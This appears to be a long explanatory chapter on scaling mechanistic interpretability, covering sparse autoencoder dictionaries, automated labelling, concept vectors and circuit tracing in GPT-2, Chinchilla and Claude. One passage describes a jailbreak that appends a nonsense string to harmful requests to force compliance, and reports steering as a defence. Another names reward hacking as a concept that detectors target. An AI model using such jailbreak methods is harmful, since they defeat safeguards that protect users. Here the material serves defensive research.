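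The penalty also makes the measured strengths too low. Suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 is present with true strength s, no other feature overlaps with it, and its measured strength is f. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 if that value is negative. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, used λ = 5, so in this simple case a true strength of 10 would be read as 7.5 and a true strength of 2 as zero. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it does significant harm however large the dictionary is.

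### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Many of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
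|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some features counted as dead may just be rare, since a feature for something that occurs once in 20 million tokens would probably not activate on the sample.

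On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, so a description of one activation is short enough to read. Together, the active features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The description can still leave out a lot, because the typical size of the error grows with the square root of the unexplained variance. If 35% of the variance is unexplained, the typical error is about 59% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

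The best-known feature responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This kind of intervention, called steering, tests whether a feature affects the output in the way its label suggests.

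Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It was active on division by zero and on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team artificially raised the feature, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they pushed it far below zero, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. Together, these tests are good evidence that the label describes something the model uses.

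The labels fit only part of the time, though. The team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each feature's description matched about a thousand texts on which the feature was active. The match was close when the feature was strongly active and poor when it was weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post written soon after the study, points out that the median text on which the Golden Gate feature is active was rated "irrelevant", and estimates from the published graph that the label suits less than 10% of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues had already argued in the study that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a fair defence of the label, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to raise an alarm whenever the code-error feature is active, because a low threshold would cause many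 false alarms and a high one would miss some errors.

These features were chosen because they are easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, the team took 100 random features and 100 random neurons, had Claude 3 Opus write an explanation of each, and tested how well the explanations predicted new activations. The features did significantly better on average. Most features also had no close counterpart among the neurons. For 82% of features, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

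### Explaining one prediction with features

With a dictionary, we can ablate concepts inside the model as well as words in the prompt. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and set each active feature to zero in turn to find which ones made "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest effect stood for a wish to be alone and for sadness.

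Looking only at the most active features would have given a less useful answer. Apart from some that respond to the start of any text, the top three responded to the wish to be alone, the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be", and the word "alone". A feature can be very active because the text contains a certain word, without having much effect on what the model writes next.

To save runs, the team also estimated each feature's effect from the gradient at a single point. The estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects, which was good enough for choosing which features to ablate.

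### One San Francisco feature becomes eleven

The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. It splits into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had already seen such feature splitting in their one-layer model. Larger dictionaries also contain new concepts. For example, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries both have a group of earthquake features, but the team found nothing related in the smallest.

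Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has. Whether San Francisco is one concept or eleven depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so two explanations of the same prediction can use different concepts without either being wrong. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called feature absorption, in which broad, common features dominate training and crowd out rarer, more specific ones.

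A larger dictionary may not keep the features that a smaller one found. The forum post examines 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest dictionary, such as spying on someone or building a nuclear weapon, and finds counterparts for only 7 among the features listed from the largest. The post raises the concern that whether an important feature appears may depend on the training seed, the random numbers from which training starts.

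This evidence is weak. A commenter replied that Anthropic's published list was probably incomplete, and said he or she was 80% confident that a full search would find more matches. The dictionaries being compared also differed in size. A better test of the seed's effect would train several dictionaries of the same size on the same data, changing only the starting numbers, and count how many features they share. If they shared few, a feature's absence from one dictionary would be little evidence about the model.

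### London boroughs and the frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues also tested how complete the dictionaries were. For each concept, they gave Claude a short phrase that named it and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary, so the dictionary clearly didn't cover everything the model had learned.

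What best predicted whether a concept had its own feature was how often its name occurred in text. The team tested this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. As a rule of thumb, for N live features,

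threshold frequency ≈ 1/N

The smallest dictionary therefore has features for most concepts that occur at least once in a million tokens, and the largest has features for most that occur at least once in 12 million. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tentatively suggests that the rule may be connected with Zipf's law, a pattern in which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. The millionth most common concept would then be a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth. If a dictionary learns roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of them will have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

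But the rule was measured on dictionaries with at most 12 million live features, so applying it to a billion means extending it more than 80-fold. The autoencoders' training text was also very similar to Claude's, so we can't tell whether a rare concept lacks a feature because it appeared too seldom in Claude's text or in the autoencoders'. If the autoencoders' text is the cause, an easy remedy for anyone interested in a particular subject is to train the autoencoder on more text about it. A commenter on the forum post had trained one only on chess data, and all of its features were about chess.

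The description may still cover a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A complete description might therefore need far fewer than a billion features, but a reader would have to work out what each combination means.

### What a billion features would cost

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. A commenter on the forum post guessed that it resembles a 70-billion-parameter model whose activations are about 8,200 numbers long, so assume a width of 8,192. Each feature then needs 8,192 numbers in the encoder and 8,192 in the decoder. A billion features would need

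2 × 8,192 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 16.4 trillion parameters

for a single layer. That is about 234 times as many as in the whole language model, if the commenter's guess is right. If 65% of features were dead, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the autoencoder would need almost 2.9 billion features to end up with a billion live ones, or about 47 trillion parameters. By the same calculation, even the existing 34-million-feature dictionary has about 550 billion.

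The computation needed for training grows faster than the number of parameters. It is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, and rare concepts require more steps because the autoencoder needs several examples of each. Something that occurs once in a billion tokens will turn up only about 100 times in 100 billion. If the amount of data has to grow in proportion to the number of features, the computation grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion is an 83-fold increase, so training would take about 7,000 times as much computation. The real factor might be somewhat lower, since in Anthropic's smaller experiments the best number of training steps grew a little more slowly than the number of features.

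Templeton and colleagues do not claim to know how many features the model has, but think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They expect that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. They call this untenable and say the field needs far more efficient algorithms. Commenters on the forum post made rough guesses below the billion-feature estimate. One guessed 67 million from the square of the model's width, and another guessed 500 million from the amount of information the model might have memorised. The lowest and highest of these three figures differ by a factor of 15, so the length of a complete list is very uncertain.

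Reading the list would be a problem too. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 12 million live features would need 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work. A billion features would take more than 4,000 years. Either list would cover only one layer of one model, which the company might replace within a year.

### Having a model write the labels

OpenAI had already tried to hand this work to a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the three steps:

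1. GPT-4 reads texts marked with how active the neuron was on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 uses only the explanation to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of some text.
3. A program compares the guesses with the neuron's real activations, and the explanation's score is how well they match.

If the explanation is "words about weather" and the text is "Heavy rain closed the airport", GPT-4 would predict a high activation on "rain" and low ones elsewhere. The score would fall if the neuron were also highly active on "airport".

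OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement (republished by AI Singapore, 2024) that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. Using a larger model to write the explanations therefore helped, but whether larger models have neurons that are harder to explain is a separate question.

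A high score shows that an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, but not what the neuron does to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested both for neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all texts about the concept in its explanation and on no others. The other changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model's use of the concept changed too. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the concept.

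Part of the trouble with labelling neurons was surely that they mix concepts, so no short label could fit them. Anthropic's comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons showed that features are better suited to automatic labelling. The steering experiments also provide the causal evidence that the neuron labels lacked, but only for the steered features.

Automatic labels let researchers search a long list of features instead of reading all of it. Templeton and colleagues could usually find the features relevant to a question with one or a few well-chosen prompts. This method works well for checking whether a suspected concept is active, but less well for ruling out unexpected ones, because it can find only features that are in the dictionary.

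### GPT-4's dictionary

Two weeks after Anthropic's study appeared, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million features for a larger model, GPT‑4, in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). The technical paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), uses a different way to keep the number of active features small. The autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero, instead of penalising activity. Researchers can then choose the number of active features directly, without a penalty that also weakens the features that remain. In a 2024 version of the paper, the team found that larger autoencoders generally did better on its measures of feature quality, which included whether the dictionary contained features the team expected to find.

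OpenAI also used a measure that is easier to interpret than variance to show how much its 16 million features missed. It replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. The result performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. It also said that many of the features it had found were hard to interpret, with no clear pattern in the texts that activated them.

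Zhang and colleagues still list the computation required as a major barrier in their April 2026 survey. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so the work grows with both the depth and width of the model, and this can limit good dictionaries to some layers or models. Dictionaries are typically 16 to 128 times as large as the model's width, or about 131,000 to 1 million features at a width of 8,192. Anthropic's largest dictionary was much larger than usual, at 4,096 times the width.

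### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Some researchers doubt that larger dictionaries are worth building. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoder features for practical ("downstream") tasks, and said it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, cite this report and two other studies as evidence that sparse autoencoders fail to find a model's true features and do worse than simpler methods in practice. They are not neutral, since they propose a competing method and some of them also wrote one of the studies they cite. But the DeepMind team's change of direction is harder to dismiss, because the team had built and studied sparse autoencoders itself.

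The disagreement is partly about what a dictionary is for. Someone who wants to detect a known concept, such as deception, can collect examples of it and look for a direction that separates them from other texts. A dictionary is learned without labeled examples and has to account for everything else in the activations too, so it is not surprising if it does worse. Its main advantage is that it may reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which a test on known concepts doesn't measure.

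### Starting from chosen concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues used the more direct method. They chose 1,036 concepts related to AI safety and paired each with an opposite, such as genuinely pursuing a goal and "reward hacking" (getting credit for a task without really doing it). They described each pair in a sentence or two, and two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. Each pair of stories shared a setting and differed, as far as possible, only in the concept.

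The researchers then ran the stories through a model, skipped the first 50 tokens of each and averaged the activations on the rest. The vector for a concept is the average for its stories minus the average for the opposite stories:

v = mean activation (concept) − mean activation (opposite)

Anything the two sets of stories share, such as language or genre, largely cancels out. Activations that point in the same direction as v suggest that the concept is present, and adding v to the activations should push the model's answers towards that concept.

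Generating all 2 million stories cost about $500, or 48 cents per pair. The cost rises only in proportion to the number of concepts, so a million pairs would cost about $480,000 and a billion would cost $480 million. Someone would also have to think of every pair, so this method can't produce a complete list either.

The vectors worked well on the six models the team tested, which all had 8 or 9 billion parameters. In samples of real conversations and web pages, the team found at least one confirmed example of every concept. They examined only the texts with the highest readings, so the result shows that the vectors can find examples, but it doesn't show how many they miss.

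The vectors also changed the models' behaviour. In one experiment, the team used a known attack that adds a string of nonsense to a harmful request to make a model comply. They then steered the model away from the directions the attack had strengthened. The harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B's answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079, while steering along random directions lowered it only to 0.377. A Llama model's score fell less, from 0.340 to 0.201, but random directions barely changed it.

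Templeton and colleagues had tried a similar subtraction on Claude, using the few examples from which they had identified each feature. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The number of examples may explain the difference. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed a vector twice from separate sets of eight stories per side, the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, it was 0.91 to 0.93. The two teams used different models, but a direction that changes this much between small samples is unlikely to be a good guide to what a model computes.

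Scherbakov and colleagues warn that even a stable vector can be misread, because a high reading may come from a related concept that points in a similar direction. Researchers who choose the concepts in advance also have to guess how the model divides up the world. In a case that Templeton and colleagues recall, researchers studying a small model trained on the board game Othello looked for directions that meant "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but the model had learned "the player to move has a piece here" and "the opponent has a piece here". A sparse autoencoder would not have started from the wrong guess, but it might not have found the right answer. In a 2024 study that Templeton and colleagues cite, Robert Aizi reported that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board in an Othello model.

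## Tracing how a large language model computes an answer

A list of features shows which concepts are active in a model, but not how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. To trace those steps, researchers look for a circuit, which is the parts of a model that carry out one behaviour and the connections between them. They have done this for GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Google DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published.

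### Which name comes next

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences that mention two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The team wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

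GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes one token's activation at a time. Only the heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to the key's token, meaning that it gives the token more weight. The head then uses these weights to average a third list from each token, called a value, and adds the result to the residual stream.

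The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. The team set out to explain the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences. But the average probability of the right name was only 49%, since a sentence can also continue with words such as "the". The circuit explains why the model prefers Mary to John, but it doesn't explain why the model writes a name at all.

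The circuit contains 26 heads:

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that John occurs twice, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Keep the name movers from attending to John |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

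### Finding the heads by patching

The main tool was activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces an internal part's output with the output it had on a different text. The researchers first ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John. They then ran it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated, and saved every head's output. Finally, they ran the model on the first sentence again, but gave one head the output it had on the second. If the logit difference fell, that head was carrying information that helped the model choose Mary.

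An attention head can affect the answer directly or through later heads, and ordinary patching measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one connection at a time. It sends the replaced output only to a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's query.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each attention head to the logits and found three heads whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to the right name. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the top five candidates for the next token in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

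Four S-inhibition heads make these name movers attend less to John. The team found them by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second John, and when the team replaced their output, the name movers gave more weight to the first John. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. The team built sentences that reversed one signal but not the other, and found that position mattered more. The team then patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found the heads that detect the repetition.

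### How much the 26 heads explain

To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of each part of the model outside it with that part's average output on the sentences with three names. Using zeros instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

The backup heads show why that score isn't enough. When the team removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over their role. Removing the name movers alone would have suggested they hardly matter, just as shuffling a user's country can make it look useless when the model also receives the user's language. The team suspects the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

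A stricter test is whether the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after both lose the same heads. They did when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for sets whose removal would make the two differ, it found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the intact model than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it diverged from the model much more easily when the team removed heads.

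The team used the circuit to make a correct prediction: if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary should confuse it. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model wrongly preferred John 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the extra sentence was not itself the problem. The team concedes that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

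The account leaves out the MLPs. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, but the team did not investigate what the MLPs contribute.

### From ten thousand connections to thirteen million

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64), which form 13,104,640 pairs. That is about 36 times as many heads but almost 1,300 times as many possible connections between them. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, but leaving out those pairs lowers the total by only about 8% for GPT-2 small and 1% for Chinchilla.

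If testing one connection on one prompt takes one run, testing every connection on 100 prompts takes about a million runs of GPT-2 small or 1.3 billion runs of Chinchilla. Each Chinchilla run also takes roughly 600 times as much compute, so the whole search would take about 760,000 times as much compute as on GPT-2 small.

Attribution patching, a gradient approximation, avoids most of these runs. If a is a head's output on the original prompt, a* its output on the altered prompt and m the logit difference, then

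effect of patching ≈ (a* − a) · ∂m/∂a

Two ordinary runs give a and a* for every head, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes replace 5,120 patching runs. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections between parts of the model. It multiplies the change in one part's output by the gradient at the input of a later part.

As in click-prediction models, the gradient at a single point can be a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. Suppose a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. A slight change in its query then barely changes its attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even if the full replacement would move that attention to another token. In the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) rates attribution patching as efficient but less precise than full patching. *Efficient Automated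 Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists approximation errors and the need for non-zero gradients among the drawbacks of existing methods.

The remedy is again to average the gradient over several points between a and a*. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 17 tasks from a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Averaging the gradient reduced the average number of wrong connections from 3.61 to 2.98 but increased the running time from 33.7 to 49.1 seconds.

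### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose a task that smaller models can't do. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about the same as guessing, when it had to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. The smaller model did slightly better, at 32%, when the team scored it on the text of the answer, so it contained some of the knowledge but could not connect it to a letter. The study covers only how the model connects the answer to its letter, not how it arrives at the right answer.

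The team could find the last step of the circuit without patching every head. Apart from a scaling factor, the final logits are the sum of what every head and MLP adds to the residual stream, so one run per prompt gives the direct contribution of each. Of the 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of these 45 from a run on one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question.

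The correct-letter heads are the most informative parts. Earlier heads collect information about the right answer at the last token of the prompt. A correct-letter head uses this information in its query, attends to the matching label and copies the letter to the output. Other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter or to all four about equally, and most of the MLPs favour one or two letters. The model's general skill at these questions therefore seems to come partly from narrow mechanisms.

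To learn what the correct-letter heads respond to, the team compressed their queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer clustered in the direction of the matching corner. The team guessed that the three dimensions encode "nth item in a list", an encoding that should work for any labels. But with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the measure of performance. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model itself did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently respond partly to a label's place in the list and partly to the letter itself.

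Lieberum and colleagues show that the methods can be run on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small, and can single out a small number of parts. But the 45 parts they identified cover only the last step of the computation, whereas the 26 heads identified in GPT-2 small cover its task from the names to the output. The team had only preliminary results on the earlier steps and described the manual work as very labour-intensive. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects in patching experiments.

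### A replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attention head or MLP can do many unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to label. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits from learned features instead of these components, using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output rather than reconstructing its own input, so its features can replace the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

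Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions.

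Because the substitute is wrong half the time, it is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the team adjusts it to each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original. The adjustment guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features describe what the original model computed.

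With the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ combines the weights on all the direct paths from s to t. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, much as the last column of the credit table added up to the applicant's gap. The team draws them as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the less influential nodes and links. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

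### How the model adds 36 and 59

The attribution graph for "36+59=" shows several parallel routes. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On others, features for the numbers' rough sizes lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. Together, these routes give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

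The features for pairs of digits are necessary because a feature can't detect a sum in one step. Its input is a contribution g from the first number plus a contribution h from the second, and it is active when the total is positive. For any such feature,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

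The team tested the graph on the original model by reversing the sign of chosen features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The model may have added 9 to itself to get the last digit, but then reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and it gave 91. The graph correctly identified separate routes for size and last digit, but it could not predict the model's exact answer when one of them failed.

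The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Error terms, fixed attention and reading time

An error term has no links leading into it, so the explanation stops wherever one has a large effect. Ameisen and colleagues measure this problem with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that does not come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter: it is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt. In one example, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. This gap is roughly what we would expect if errors compound along a path, since keeping 80% at each step leaves 64% after two steps and 51% after three.

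Making a graph small enough to read lowers its completeness further. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

People still have to interpret the pruned graph, which often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. At one minute per node, labelling 200 nodes would take more than three hours, not counting the time needed to follow the links. The team generally found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method was good enough at grouping similar features.

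An attribution graph also doesn't explain why the heads attended to particular tokens, because it holds the attention weights fixed. It shows only what information the heads moved. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph for the same sentence would show "Mary" reaching the output but would omit the mechanism that steered attention away from "John". The GPT-2 study explains the attention but leaves out the MLPs.

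The local replacement model may also reach the right output by different steps from the original model. To check, the team made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries increased the errors in the size of the effects. Predictions about single pairs of features were more reliable, and their influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects the team measured by ablation. The team treats the graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions, which seems right given these results.

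### One prompt, one task and the whole model

The graph for 36 + 59 does not explain how the model adds other numbers, translates or writes code. To describe addition more generally, Ameisen and colleagues studied the features active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the links between these features made sense. But this one task involved 2,931 prominent features in the 18-layer model. Extending the approach to every feature is harder, because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Such links never affect an output, but they make it hard to find the links that do.

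A circuit for a whole task can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, each with one repeated name. In the sentences that repeat Mary, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second Mary, a behavior that the published circuit does not cover.

There may not even be a single right circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several incompatible circuits can fit even a tiny network. An invented network shows how this can happen. It has to decide whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on, where 1 means on and 0 means off. It has four units:

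h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(a − b)

h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

The network answers "yes" if the output is above ¼. If we keep only h₁ and h₂ and set the others to zero, it still answers correctly for all four inputs. It appears to count the switches that are on and make a correction when there are two. If we keep only h₃ and h₄, it is also always correct, but it appears to check whether either switch's value exceeds the other's. The two circuits have no unit in common, and neither works if we remove one of its units. A researcher who found only one circuit could easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

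Removing the same units from the circuit and from the whole network would reveal the mistake. Without h₁ and h₂, the first circuit has no units left, but the network still works. However, Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of the possible removals, because 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million.

### Learning circuits by regression

Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper method, CircuitLasso, that needs no interventions. It runs the model once on each text, records the activations and uses linear regression to predict later features from earlier ones. For two layers, it looks for the weights A that minimise

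|Z₂ − AᵀZ₁|² + λ Σ|Aᵢⱼ|

Z₁ and Z₂ contain the features' activations on all the texts in the earlier and later layers, respectively. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the remaining links form the circuit. With 30,000 features in each layer, A has 900 million possible links, too many to test individually by patching.

On the 17 test tasks, where the components were parts of the model rather than autoencoder features, CircuitLasso got 3.16 connections wrong on average and took 16.3 seconds. It was almost as accurate as the averaged-gradient method and took a third of the time. A nonlinear version lowered the average to 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one, making it slower than the averaged-gradient method.

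The team also compared its method with SHIFT, an older method based on interventions, for selecting sparse autoencoder features in larger models.

| Model | SHIFT (seconds) | CircuitLasso (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 257.6 | 36.5 | 7.1 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371.2 | 47.2 | 7.9 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908.4 | 107.4 | 8.5 times |

The task was to predict people's professions from their biographies, using training data in which gender was a misleading clue. The team used CircuitLasso and SHIFT to select important features, then identified by hand the ones related to gender and removed them. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8% to 81.5% with CircuitLasso and to 77.1% with SHIFT. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised these figures to 96.9% and 96.0%.

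This saves time, but the experiment ranked features in only one layer, so it did not trace a circuit through a model with 9 billion parameters. The times also exclude interpreting the selected features, 59 in the largest model. A simpler method that fits a classifier to a few features reached 95.0%, so a circuit was hardly necessary for the task.

Regression also can't distinguish a cause from a correlation. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this correlation spurious and think it probably arose because the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. Patching could show whether the link is causal by changing the first feature and measuring the second. It would make sense to shortlist links with regression and test them with patching.

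### Circuit work on larger models since

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular models whose parameters are public. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs online, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Yin and colleagues also cite a 2024 method that learns which connections it can remove. Its developers applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. Chinchilla is still the largest model of known size in these studies. Yin and colleagues leave tracing a full circuit in a modern family of models to future work.

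Researchers continue to test new methods on GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same sentence task to study the model's mistakes and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The original study reported 99.3% but only compared the two names, so the later study may have used a stricter test.

The task is now so well known that it is less useful for testing automated methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and identifies individual heads by number, though the answer wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An AI agent asked to find this circuit could therefore succeed by recalling published descriptions of it, so a fair test needs an unpublished circuit.

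## Whether larger models are always harder to explain

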